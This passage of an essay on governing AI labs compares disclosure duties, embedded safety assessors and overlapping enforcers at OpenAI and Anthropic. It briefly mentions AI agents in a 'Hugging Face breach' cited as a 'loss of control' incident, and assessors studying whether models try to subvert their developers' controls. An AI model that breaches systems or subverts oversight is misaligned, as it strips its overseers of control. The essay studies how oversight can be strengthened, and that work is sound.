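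Meta can also meet the deadline without giving an answer. When the Board criticized the company's overhaul of its content rules in April 2025, it asked Meta to assess whether the changes could have uneven effects around the world, especially in countries in crisis, according to The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). Meta replied on June 20, two days before the deadline, but nearly a year later, Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, a table last updated in June 2026, still listed the request as "assessing feasibility". The table gave the same status to a simpler request, to remove the word "transgenderism" from Meta's hateful conduct policy.

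The number of recommendations that Meta omitted or reframed rose by ten in a year. This may be the worst kind of reply, because a company that answers an easier question seems to have met its duty. The Board catches these cases because its staff compare each reply with the original request, but its main remedy is more publicity. Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* describes a five-year review in which the Board claimed gains in transparency but admitted frustrations.

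Still, Meta has carried out 107 recommendations at least in part, which is a substantial number for an adviser that cannot compel anyone. Meta might have made some of these changes anyway. But the duty to reply lets outsiders check how Meta handled each recommendation, which they could not do if Meta were free to ignore the Board.

An AI lab could owe the same duty to give reasons to an embedded assessor who has no power to stop a release. It would also need a second deadline, after which an answer of "assessing feasibility" would count as a refusal that the lab must defend.

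### Comply or explain

For decades, listed British companies have had to either follow each provision of a corporate governance code or say why they have not, under a system known as "comply or explain". Shareholders are supposed to judge the explanation.

Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2005), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, examined the annual reports of 245 large non-financial companies between 1998 and 2004. They checked compliance with eight provisions of the governance code, such as having enough independent directors. Compliance per provision rose from about 77% to 91% over the period. But when companies departed from the code, they gave a genuine explanation only about two times in ten. Roughly six in ten departures came with an unconvincing explanation, and two in ten came with none.

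The researchers counted an explanation as genuine if it gave specific, checkable facts about the company. For instance, the engineering group BBA said it had not yet named a senior independent director because three new non-executives had joined in the past year and the board needed time to settle. Reuters said only that it considered such an appointment unnecessary at present. The researchers did not judge whether any reason made business sense, so their count probably overstates how many explanations were good.

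Shareholders seemed not to care whether a company's explanation was good or weak. Companies rarely improved a weak explanation and instead repeated it each year until they gave in and complied. The supermarket chain Morrison ignored six of the eight provisions and had no non-executive directors, but investors left it alone while profits were good. It appointed its first non-executive director in March 2005, after taking over a rival and issuing a string of profit warnings. The equivalent at an AI lab would be that nobody asks about vague approvals until after an accident.

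The explanations did contain useful information. Companies that complied or gave specific reasons returned about 5% a year more to investors than those that gave general reasons or none. Weak explanations were probably often a sign of a badly run board rather than a cause of the lower returns, and investors could have seen this from documents they already had.

Arcot and colleagues still described problems with enforcement and monitoring when their study appeared in a journal in 2010. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which maintains the code, then informally checked about 60 annual reports and accepted that criticism of the explanations was sometimes fair (FRC, *What constitutes an explanation under Comply or Explain*, 2012). The FRC suggested that a company should give the background, argue convincingly for its choice, describe what it is doing about any added risk, and say when it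 expects to comply (CFA Institute, *To Comply or Not to Comply*, 2012). This approach would work quite well for a lab that rejects safety advice, particularly because the lab would have to describe how it is reducing the risk in the meantime.

Better drafting does not give readers the time and power to object. A commentary in the governance magazine Board Agenda argued that apathetic shareholders allow poor explanations to persist, and recommended a separate body to monitor the quality of explanations. AI labs need such a body more than listed companies do, because the people their missions are meant to benefit have no shares or votes.

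### Explaining a departure

An enforcer who resigns in frustration usually knows things that outsiders would like to know, but has good reasons to leave without saying why, since people who leave on bad terms can lose friends and later jobs. Two legal rules are meant to get the information disclosed anyway.

In the UK, an auditor who stops auditing a listed company must send it a statement of the reasons. Failing to do so is an offence. If the statement raises matters that shareholders or creditors should know about, the company must send them a copy within 14 days or ask a court to block its circulation. The court will block it only if the auditor is seeking needless publicity for defamatory claims. The auditor also sends the statement to the audit regulator, so the company cannot suppress it by negotiating an amicable departure.

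In the United States, if a director of a public company resigns over a disagreement about its operations, policies or practices, and an executive knows this, the company must describe the disagreement in a public filing within four business days. It must show the director what it has written and publish any letter the director sends in reply.

The Securities and Exchange Commission enforced this rule against Hewlett-Packard in 2007. Tom Perkins had quit the company's board the year before in anger over a leak investigation in which private detectives obtained directors' phone records under false identities. Hewlett-Packard announced his resignation without giving a reason because it had concluded, with legal advice, that he had only quarreled with the chair. Perkins objected publicly, and the commission found that the company should have disclosed the disagreement. Hewlett-Packard accepted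 an order not to break the rule again, without admitting fault or paying a penalty to the commission. The disagreement became public because Perkins could contradict the company and a regulator was willing to listen.

The rule doesn't help if a director stays silent or cites other commitments. It also would not cover several important people at AI labs. Once Anthropic lists its shares, the rule will cover the company's directors but not the trustees who elect most of them. If OpenAI lists, the rule will not cover Zico Kolter or Paul Christiano, because they are directors only of the nonprofit.

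For now, outsiders depend on people who leave to volunteer their reasons. When Christiano left Anthropic's trust in 2024, he told TIME that he had resigned before taking a government job. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI's safety leadership the same spring, chose to write that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman acknowledged this and said the company had more to do. The trustees who "concluded their terms" at Anthropic in January 2026 had no duty to say whether they had wanted to stay.

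A duty to explain departures would make it harder for a lab to buy the silence of people who leave. Those who have promised not to disparage the lab could still explain why they left, provided the lab exempted the required statement from the promise. The statement should go to the attorney general and the remaining enforcers as well as to the lab, just as the auditor's statement also goes to the regulator.

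### Two silences at OpenAI

OpenAI's board announced Altman's dismissal in a short statement on November 17, 2023. The board said, without giving examples, that he had not been consistently candid with the directors, that this had hindered their work, and that they had lost confidence in him.

The board had examples, as Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, later testified that he had prepared a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct for the independent directors. But employees, investors and Microsoft had nothing to weigh against their own interest in getting Altman back. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave and complaining that the board had never provided written evidence for its allegations. Altman returned after five days.

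A fuller statement might well have failed to save the board, since staff held valuable equity and Microsoft had offered them jobs. But specific allegations would have forced Altman's supporters to dispute facts and given wavering employees a reason to wait.

The gap also let others supply the explanation. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of a law firm's review, which attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety. In 2026, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*, jurors in the Musk trial watched testimony from former directors who said they had raised concerns about OpenAI's safety processes. Both accounts could be true, because directors can worry about safety and also fire someone for misleading them. Without detailed reasons from the time, outsiders can't easily tell how much each concern mattered.

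Kolter testified that the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) twice formally requested a delay, which outsiders learned only because Musk sued. OpenAI has published no reasons for either request. Kolter's account is consistent with a three-day delay while staff found a missing document or a three-month delay while they fixed a dangerous flaw, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee used its power well.

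Not For Private Gain lists concessions from OpenAI's agreements with the two attorneys general, and none of them requires the committee to explain a decision. Kolter mentioned a final review of each model, which would be a natural time to write an explanation. A page would be enough if it named the main risk, the evidence the committee relied on, and any condition the company had to meet before release.

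### What reasons cost, and who should read them

A board that accuses a chief executive of lying may face a defamation suit, so its lawyers will usually advise it to say very little. The law can reduce this risk by protecting honest statements that people have a duty to make. Written reasons can also help a board defend itself. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel in 2024, told TIME that a public benefit corporation's shareholders would find it harder to sue directors for putting safety ahead of profit. Dated, written reasons describing the danger would make such a suit even harder.

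Publishing the reasons for a safety decision may help attackers. If a committee delays a model because it can break into a particular kind of server, criminals could learn what to try from the published finding. Reasons can also reveal trade secrets, so a lab may have a legitimate objection to publishing them, but it can also use trade secrecy as an excuse to withhold them.

In an emergency, an enforcer should be able to halt a model first and explain later. A one-sentence reason on the day and a full explanation within two weeks would be enough. Releases should not get the same allowance, because a lab can lift a halt but cannot recall a model once the public has downloaded its files.

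Boilerplate is the problem most likely to defeat a duty to give reasons. If a committee must explain hundreds of minor decisions, its lawyers will write one paragraph and reuse it. Limiting the duty to major releases, refusals, removals and departures would keep the explanations few enough for somebody to read them all.

Giving reasons confidentially addresses several of these worries. The SSC could send its full explanation in confidence to the California and Delaware attorneys general, who have legal powers that the public lacks. OpenAI's leaders already have to meet them regularly, though Not For Private Gain notes that nothing about the frequency or content of these meetings is public. A confidential statement can name the vulnerability, the employee and the failed test, so it may be more candid than a public one.

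It also has far fewer readers. An attorney general's office may lack the expertise to spot a weak technical argument, or may hesitate to confront a large local employer. Nobody outside the office could compare one decision with the next or notice if it stopped reading the reasons.

A designer could limit this loss by requiring a short public notice whenever the committee files a sealed statement, with the date, the model and whether the committee approved, delayed or refused it. The full text could follow after a fixed period, with only the dangerous details removed. The Federal Reserve similarly releases transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after about five years. AI models go out of date much faster, so a year might be enough. Committee members would then know that their reasons would become public while most of them were probably still in office.

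## What should be reported to the public, and who controls the report?

A duty to give reasons covers one decision at a time. It doesn't cover an incident that nobody referred to the enforcer, a document that the lab refused to hand over, or a year in which a committee met twice and objected to nothing. A periodic report can cover all of these because it is due on a fixed date, whether or not there is a decision to explain.

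It matters who writes the report. For instance, Meta's summary of its replies to the Oversight Board was far more favorable than the Board's count. A lab's own report has some advantages, since management knows far more about the company than a part-time overseer does. But the overseer is better placed to tell the public which of its requests the lab didn't meet. The best arrangement is probably for the overseer to write part of the report and for the lab to have no right to edit that part.

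### What to put in a report

| Item | What to publish | What readers could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Matters referred | How many models and incidents management sent to the enforcer, and how soon | Whether the enforcer hears about trouble in time |
| Information refused | Each request the lab turned down, with its grounds | Whether the lab controls the evidence |
| Interventions | Delays, conditions and refusals, next to the number of approvals | How often the enforcer uses its powers |
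| Dissents | The vote on each major decision | Whether members ever disagree |
| Budget | Money, staff hours and who paid | Whether the enforcer could have done the work |
| Conflicts of interest | Members' shareholdings, outside jobs and recusals | Who might gain from a decision |

Most of these figures are misleading in isolation. Kolter testified that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) twice formally requested a delay. Two requests would suggest a strict committee if it had reviewed four models, but a relaxed one if it had reviewed forty. A committee that reports no interventions may have seen only safe models, or it may have seen very little.

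The number of matters referred helps to distinguish these cases, particularly when someone else has also counted the incidents. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is an allegation in a lawsuit, but if OpenAI published how many incidents management had referred to the SSC, readers could compare the two numbers.

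Without a regular public list of conflicts of interest, people may learn about them only through a lawsuit. The *OpenAI Report Card* describes a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after its agreement with California. Evidence from the Musk trial showed that Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Adam D'Angelo, who sits on the SSC, held personal stakes in Cerebras. The *Report Card* calls this part of a pattern of self-dealing. These stakes don't prove that anyone steered the contract, but the public should have been able to learn about them without a trial.

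### OpenAI's yearly mission report

OpenAI's agreements with the two attorneys general require the company to publish a yearly report showing progress toward its mission. The restructuring closed in late October 2025, so the first report was due about a year later. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain set out eight topics the report should cover.

| Topic | What the group asked OpenAI to disclose |
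|---|---|
| Scope of "safety and security" | The contract wording that determines which decisions need the SSC's approval |
| Use of the SSC's powers | When and how it delayed models or required safeguards, its part in the decisions before the Hugging Face breach, and whether it reviewed OpenAI's Pentagon contract |
| The SSC's resources | Money, staff and access to technology, with figures that readers can track over time |
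| Incidents | How the company kept the SSC informed, and what the SSC did |
| Dual loyalties | Cases where directors' duties to the two boards conflicted, and what they decided |
| Stop and assist | Whether OpenAI would still stop competing with a safety-conscious rival close to AGI and help it instead, and how it has prepared to do so |
| Stock market listing | Whether the powers of the nonprofit and the SSC would survive one |
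| Independence | Which directors count as independent, and by what standard |

This is a good list, but it omits dissents and refused requests, two of the things a captured committee would find hardest to explain. The main problem is that the company writes the report. On incidents, for example, OpenAI's management would be judging how well it had informed its own overseer, which the SSC could judge better. Kolter and Christiano, who have no vote on the company's board, should sign the SSC's part of the report.

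A duty to demonstrate progress also encourages a company to report good news. The company could fill fifty pages with medical research and classroom software, all of it true and relevant to benefiting humanity, and barely mention oversight.

The company can also change the promises that readers judge it by. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, commits it to working with third parties on evaluations. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European rules. Not For Private Gain points out that the second document says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders, and that this is the document OpenAI can be penalized for breaching under California's AI safety law. A yearly report should therefore list every safety commitment that the company has weakened,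 dropped or replaced since the previous report.

### From private reports to promised access

Embedded assessors write their own reports, which should solve the problem of a lab assessing itself. But their contract with the lab can control what they see and publish. They cannot stop a release, so most of their influence depends on what they can tell others.

Publication terms have varied considerably. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several AI companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR wrote each company a private report, the companies approved which non-public information METR could publish, and METR then wrote the public version.

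That summer METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, piloted an embedded review of OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. They said they expected more openness in future.

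On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, and Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. The evaluators were promised "employee-like access". Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, made the case for such access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Companies had often let outsiders test only the finished model, shortly before its release, but the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to trouble, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone.

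The next day, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed a method in which assessors try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. It warned that the approach might achieve little if assessors lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

In October, METR proposed a broad survey of how a developer's models misbehave, meant to establish the worst plausible outcomes. Mother Jones quotes METR's view that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". METR also wanted to analyze incidents inside the company, and used Hugging Face as its example.

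### The four assessments at OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo, Transluce, and Goodfire. Transluce, a research lab, will examine OpenAI's own safety tests. Goodfire specializes in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
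| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, still needs an agreed scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models; about eight more weeks intended for early 2027 |
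| Goodfire | The insides of models during training, to find and fix problems | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience; Goodfire will also publish findings |

OpenAI said assessors would receive source code, training data, monitoring systems, technical documents and checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training), as each assessment required. They would also talk with the researchers responsible. Outsiders who tested only finished models usually got much less access. OpenAI linked the program to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement it and other technology companies had signed in September.

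The terms still fall well short of employee-like access. OpenAI chooses which of its staff Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. The assessors get no access to OpenAI's internal Slack. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR about interviews with employees: "They tell you what you're missing" (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026).

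OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no settled standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Both points are fair for a first attempt, but Altman did not describe a gradual approach in his pledge. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assessment is "less expansive" than the one METR proposed.

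Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, welcomed the program and the choice of assessors but saw a larger gap in that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That is the central question for a mission enforcer. A careful study of one training run could find nothing wrong while the company ignored its release policy elsewhere.

Apollo seems to share some of the critics' doubts. It called the arrangement a pilot *towards* embedded evaluations. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that in December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". This is a single report from a minor outlet, so it needs some caution. If it is accurate, it also suggests that at least one safeguard in the agreement works, because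 Apollo criticized its host in public while the pilot was still running.

TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, published on November 18, reports that Anthropic proposed embedded evaluators first, but that OpenAI appeared to be the first company to act on the idea. If that is right, Anthropic's pledge promised more than OpenAI's terms but was a weaker safeguard, because critics can read OpenAI's terms and find fault with them.

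### Three dismissals

About six weeks before the announcement, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside evaluators who examined it.

OpenAI said the three fired researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns. The researchers called the explanation a pretext. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him on his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was talking too much to outside safety organizations. He said he had never shared the company's intellectual property, and invited OpenAI to put any specific concerns to the three in writing.

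In an open letter, they urged OpenAI to keep its promise on embedded assessors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models' reasoning, and to let its researchers talk openly with outside ones. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reported that OpenAI also said there had been a further breach of trust that the researchers' statements did not mention. The article was skeptical but acknowledged that a company can have legal and ethical reasons not to publish such details.

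Outsiders cannot tell who is right. The three people may have mishandled confidential files, or the company may have used a minor breach to get rid of employees it found troublesome. What the remaining staff believe matters at least as much to the assessors. An employee who thinks three colleagues lost their jobs for talking to outsiders will probably say less, even if that belief is false.

Fear does more damage when a lab has also narrowed the list of interviewees. Suppose each employee who knows about a problem has a 10% chance of mentioning it, independently of the others. If the assessor can speak to only five of them, the chance that at least one does is

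$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%.$$

If fear cuts the individual chance to 2%, the chance of hearing about the problem falls to about 10%. With a hundred such employees free to talk, it would still be about 87%. The numbers are invented, and employees' decisions are hardly independent, but an assessor who can hear from many people is much less vulnerable to employees' fear of speaking than one who relies on a short list.

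The letter also asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. Clear rules would help whichever account of the dismissals is true. A simple rule would let any employee speak to an embedded assessor without permission and make the assessor responsible for confidentiality.

### Which clauses could hide a bad finding?

Nearly every restriction in Apollo's agreement has a legitimate purpose, so it helps to ask what else a lab could do with it.

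| Restriction | What it can protect | What it could hide | Limit on its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI may request redactions | Trade secrets and security weaknesses | The evidence that would convince readers | Not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
| OpenAI may withhold data for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | The same | Problems that appear only in the missing data | Not merely because the data is unfavorable |
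| Statements by employees need OpenAI's attestation | Staff privacy, and the company's name against rumor | Anything that employees know but the records don't show | Apollo may publish what it can establish independently |
| OpenAI selects interviewees | Staff time and unrelated projects | The views of worried employees | Apollo may suggest or request others |
| The work covers agreed claims, models and periods | Unrelated projects | Any problem elsewhere | Apollo may list the questions it could not assess |

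Redaction is probably not the most dangerous power. Apollo can publish its conclusions even when OpenAI removes the evidence for them, so a reader of the final report would at least learn that Apollo had found something. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* also describes OpenAI's agreement not to conceal data merely because it might be unfavorable.

The attestation rule is more troubling. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the team switched off a monitor for a week because it slowed down training. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it another way. The proof may be in logs from outside the agreed period, or in Slack messages Apollo hasn't been shown. OpenAI can reasonably object that an engineer may be wrong and that a company shouldn't have to answer for every offhand remark. It could address this by letting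 Apollo publish the remark as unconfirmed, with OpenAI's reply next to it.

Limiting the scope of a review can prevent a finding from being made, and readers can't see the omission as they could see a redaction. Transluce cannot share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Outsiders know least about these models, and the Hugging Face incident began with models still in training.

Apollo's main protection is its right to tell the public about its limits. Apollo can disclose when OpenAI declines to attest to something, and it can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the deal. They are a clear improvement on the summer's review of OpenAI's monitoring, when the evaluators could not disclose the redactions.

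As a rough illustration, suppose there is a 30% chance that a lab has a serious problem, and the assessor would always find it. If the lab can silently suppress half of such findings, a clean report still leaves about an 18% chance of a problem. If the assessor must publish a notice whenever something is missing, a clean report without a notice is good evidence that nothing is wrong.

A notice means less when the lab also withholds harmless material. Let $q$ be the chance of a problem and $t$ the chance that the lab withholds something when there is no problem. If the lab withholds something whenever there is a problem, the chance of a problem given a notice is

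$$\frac{q}{q+(1-q)t}.$$

With $q$ at 30% and $t$ at 10%, a notice raises the chance of a problem to about 81%. With $t$ at 60%, the chance rises only to about 42%, and if every report has redactions, a notice gives readers no information. A lab could therefore hide one bad finding among dozens of trivial redactions. The assessor can counter this by marking each gap, naming the grounds the lab gave, and explaining which conclusion the gap weakens.

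Someone also has to decide whether a disputed passage is confidential. If the lab decides alone, it can prolong the dispute until the model in question is obsolete. An outside lawyer whom both sides accepted in advance could read the passage and rule within two weeks. If the lawyer missed that deadline, the assessor would publish the report with the passage blanked out and marked as disputed, so stalling would not delay the rest of the report.

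A cooling-off period addresses a different risk, that assessors will go easy on a lab that might later hire them or buy their organization. METR refuses payment from labs for its evaluations, but that doesn't rule out a later job offer. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favor, but an assessor hoping for such an offer would have a strong reason to stay on good terms with the lab. A rule could bar the lab from hiring an assessor's team, or buying the assessor, for a year or two after the final report. A lab would want a similar limit on assessors joining its competitors, because they could take the lab's secrets with them.

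### What publicity can spoil

An enforcer that must publish its record will want to do work that looks good to readers. Spending three months checking whether a monitor covers internal training runs won't make news the way delaying a famous model does, even though that monitoring might have caught the Hugging Face agents. If readers judge the SSC by how many releases it delays, it has a reason to delay some that are fine and to neglect models the company uses only internally. Publishing the share of internal models and incidents it reviewed would reduce this pressure, because readers would also credit it for routine work.

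Publicity can also change what people say in meetings. The Federal Reserve decided to release its meeting transcripts after the public learned in 1993 that it had kept them for years. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008) that members then became less willing to voice disagreement with the chair's proposals.

Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat studied the same change in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018). They found evidence that publicity made members conform more but also work harder, and judged the second effect larger. But central bankers discuss shared economic data, while an AI lab's enforcer may depend on information from one nervous engineer, so it seems wiser to publish the SSC's votes and written reasons than a transcript of its discussions.

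Staff need stronger protection than committee members do. American pilots can report safety problems, including their own mistakes, to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes identifying details before it shares the reports. An embedded assessor could similarly publish how many employees raised a concern and what it was about, without naming them or their teams. This would protect employees much better if anyone at the company could talk to the assessor. With only five approved interviewees, management could often guess who had spoken.

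## Are several overlapping enforcers harder to capture than one?

An assessor who publishes a worrying finding needs someone else to act on it. At OpenAI that could be the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can halt a release, or a state attorney general, who can sue. Having several enforcers seems safer than having one, because a lab that had captured the committee would still have to deal with the attorney general. How much safer depends on whether each enforcer can act alone, whether they do the same job, and whether the same pressure could capture them all.

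### Three enforcers in numbers

Suppose three enforcers are each meant to stop dangerous models, and the lab has a 30% chance of capturing each. If the captures are independent and any one enforcer can halt a release alone, a dangerous model gets through only when the lab has captured all three:

$$0.3^3 = 0.027.$$

If two enforcers must agree before anything stops, the lab needs to capture only two:

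$$3(0.3)^2(0.7) + 0.3^3 = 0.216.$$

That is only somewhat better than the 30% risk with a single enforcer. If all three must agree to a halt, one captured enforcer can block it, and the risk rises to 65.7%.

The figure of 2.7% depends heavily on independence. Suppose one shared cause, such as management hiding an incident from everybody, captures all three with probability 0.2. For each enforcer's overall risk to stay at 0.3, other causes must capture each one with probability 0.125 in the remaining cases, since $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.125 = 0.3$. The chance that all three fail is then

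$$0.2 + 0.8(0.125)^3 \approx 0.202.$$

Adding a fourth enforcer, or a tenth, could not bring this below 20% if the same cause would capture them too.

When any enforcer can act alone, a mistake by any one of them can also do harm. If each of the three independently has a 10% chance of wrongly blocking a sound release, at least one will block it 27.1% of the time.

| | Any one can halt | Two must agree | All three must agree |
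|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous release gets through, independent captures | 2.7% | 21.6% | 65.7% |
| Dangerous release gets through, shared cause | 20.2% | 23.4% | 46.4% |
| Sound release wrongly blocked | 27.1% | 2.8% | 0.1% |

A designer could combine the first two columns by letting any one enforcer hold a release for two weeks and requiring two to extend the hold. A sound release would then face an average delay of just under four days and a 2.8% chance of being blocked for longer than two weeks. A lasting halt would still need two honest enforcers, but a single honest enforcer would have two weeks to persuade a colleague or go to court.

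All of this assumes the three enforcers do the same job. If one reviews releases, another investigates incidents and another checks for conflicts of interest, no one else does the work of a captured one. There is then a 65.7% chance that the lab has captured at least one of them and escaped scrutiny in that area.

### How dividing the evidence makes silence harder to buy

Even enforcers with different jobs can protect one another from capture. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort, 1999) shows how, building on the same kind of supervision model as Tirole's. In the model, a firm knows two things about its costs that the legislature does not. A single regulator may find evidence of both and can then sell the firm its complete silence. If the legislature instead assigns each subject to a different regulator, neither knows what the other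 has found, so neither can tell exactly what its own silence is worth to the firm. This makes corrupt bargains harder to strike, and the legislature can keep both regulators honest with smaller rewards.

A much simpler example shows part of the effect. Suppose a lab wants to hide a failed safety test, which only an assessor knows about, and a break-in by its agents, which only the SSC knows about. Hiding both is worth 100 to the lab, but hiding one while the other comes out is worth only 10. Let $s$ be the chance that the SSC keeps quiet. The assessor's silence is then worth

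$$90s + 10(1-s) = 10 + 80s.$$

The lab would pay up to 90 for the assessor's silence if the SSC is certain to keep quiet, but at most 26 if the SSC has a 20% chance of keeping quiet. One honest enforcer therefore lowers the other's $B$, the value of what the lab can offer it or withhold from it.

The benefit disappears if the two enforcers bargain with the lab together, since they then act like a single regulator. Dividing the evidence can also lead to bad decisions, even when both enforcers are honest. Suppose a model can break into servers and the lab's monitoring is broken. Either problem may be tolerable without the other, so an enforcer who knows about only one could reasonably approve a release that an enforcer who knew about both would stop. It would be better to let separate enforcers collect the evidence and then require them to share it with each other directly, without going through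 the lab.

### When each layer relies on the others

Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear accidents, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding layers of protection can make a system less safe. He was writing about proposals made after the September 11 attacks to put more guards at nuclear sites. An extra guard might be the insider who helps a thief. Guards may also grow less watchful because they expect colleagues to notice trouble. Managers who feel well protected may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

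Two reviewers can catch fewer dangerous models than one if each relies on the other to find problems. If one careful reviewer catches 80% of dangerous models, two equally careful reviewers working independently would catch 96%. But if each becomes less careful and catches only 50%, together they catch 75%, less than the one careful reviewer. Two reviewers do better than that reviewer only if each still catches more than about 55%.

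AI oversight seems quite vulnerable to this. The SSC might approve a model because outside assessors reported no serious problem, even though their agreement covered only part of its training. An attorney general's office with few AI specialists might assume that the SSC had looked at the rest. The lab might run a riskier experiment because so many people were watching. Extra assessors also create a version of Sagan's insider problem, because anyone with access to an unreleased model's files might leak them.

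The remedy is to make each enforcer record what it checked itself and what it took from others, because if three approvals all cite the same test, the lab has passed only one check.

### How separate are OpenAI's enforcers?

| Enforcer | What it can do alone | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| SSC | Require safeguards or halt a release | Close ties to the company's board; facts come from management |
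| OpenAI Foundation's board | Replace the company's directors; refuse some major changes | Nearly the same people as the company's board |
| California's attorney general | Issue subpoenas and sue | The state's economic interest; little technical staff of its own |
| Delaware's attorney general | Sue on behalf of the nonprofit's beneficiaries | Delaware earns a large part of its revenue from company registrations |
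| Embedded assessors | Publish findings, within their agreements | OpenAI chose them and controls their access |
| Courts | Issue binding orders | Can act only when someone entitled to sue brings a case |

The SSC and the Foundation's board are too closely connected to count as two independent enforcers. The SSC is a committee of the board, and most of the board's members are also directors of the company. Besides dismissing the company's directors, the Foundation can veto some of the company's decisions. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, the company needs the Foundation's written approval to sell material assets, to amend the part of its charter that states the mission, or, in most cases, to create new shares that can vote on directors. But to use this veto, the same people would usually have to reject as Foundation board members a change they had proposed as company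 directors.

The enforcers also differ in how quickly they can act. The SSC can stop a release planned for next week, but an attorney general would have to persuade a judge to stop it, and an assessor could only warn people. OpenAI may therefore have only one enforcer for urgent decisions, even though the table lists several.

### What the attorneys general can demand

The attorneys general are the enforcers most separate from OpenAI, which neither appoints nor pays them. When California Attorney General Rob Bonta agreed not to oppose the restructuring, his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) presented the outcome as concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized".

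Senior members of the company must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and more often if needed. Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must work with the office on an agenda beforehand and provide timely information about its operations and its progress toward the mission.

The memorandum does not mention the SSC in this schedule, although the SSC is the committee most likely to know about a dangerous model. Adding its chair would let the attorney general compare the chair's account with management's, and Laffont and Martimort's result supports this kind of check.

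The requirement that OpenAI give the attorney general 21 days' notice before certain major changes also has some force. He can have experts review the notice at the nonprofit's expense. A notice that omits material facts doesn't count as filed, so OpenAI can't let the 21 days run out while it withholds documents. But the memorandum gives him no veto, so if OpenAI went ahead after 21 days, he would have to take it to court.

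His promise not to object was also conditional on OpenAI having left out no material facts, and he reserved all his other rights. If OpenAI had misled him, he could argue that the promise no longer bound him, but he would then have to challenge a restructuring that had already happened.

Delaware's list of rights is shorter. The Delaware Department of Justice announced that its attorney general, Kathy Jennings, would get advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", but did not list regular meetings or paid experts. During her original review, she hired her own lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. Her notice right is worded more broadly than California's 21-day list and might cover the replacement of the SSC's chair, which California's probably does not. If so, it would fill a gap in California's list, provided the two offices talk to each other.

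### California sues

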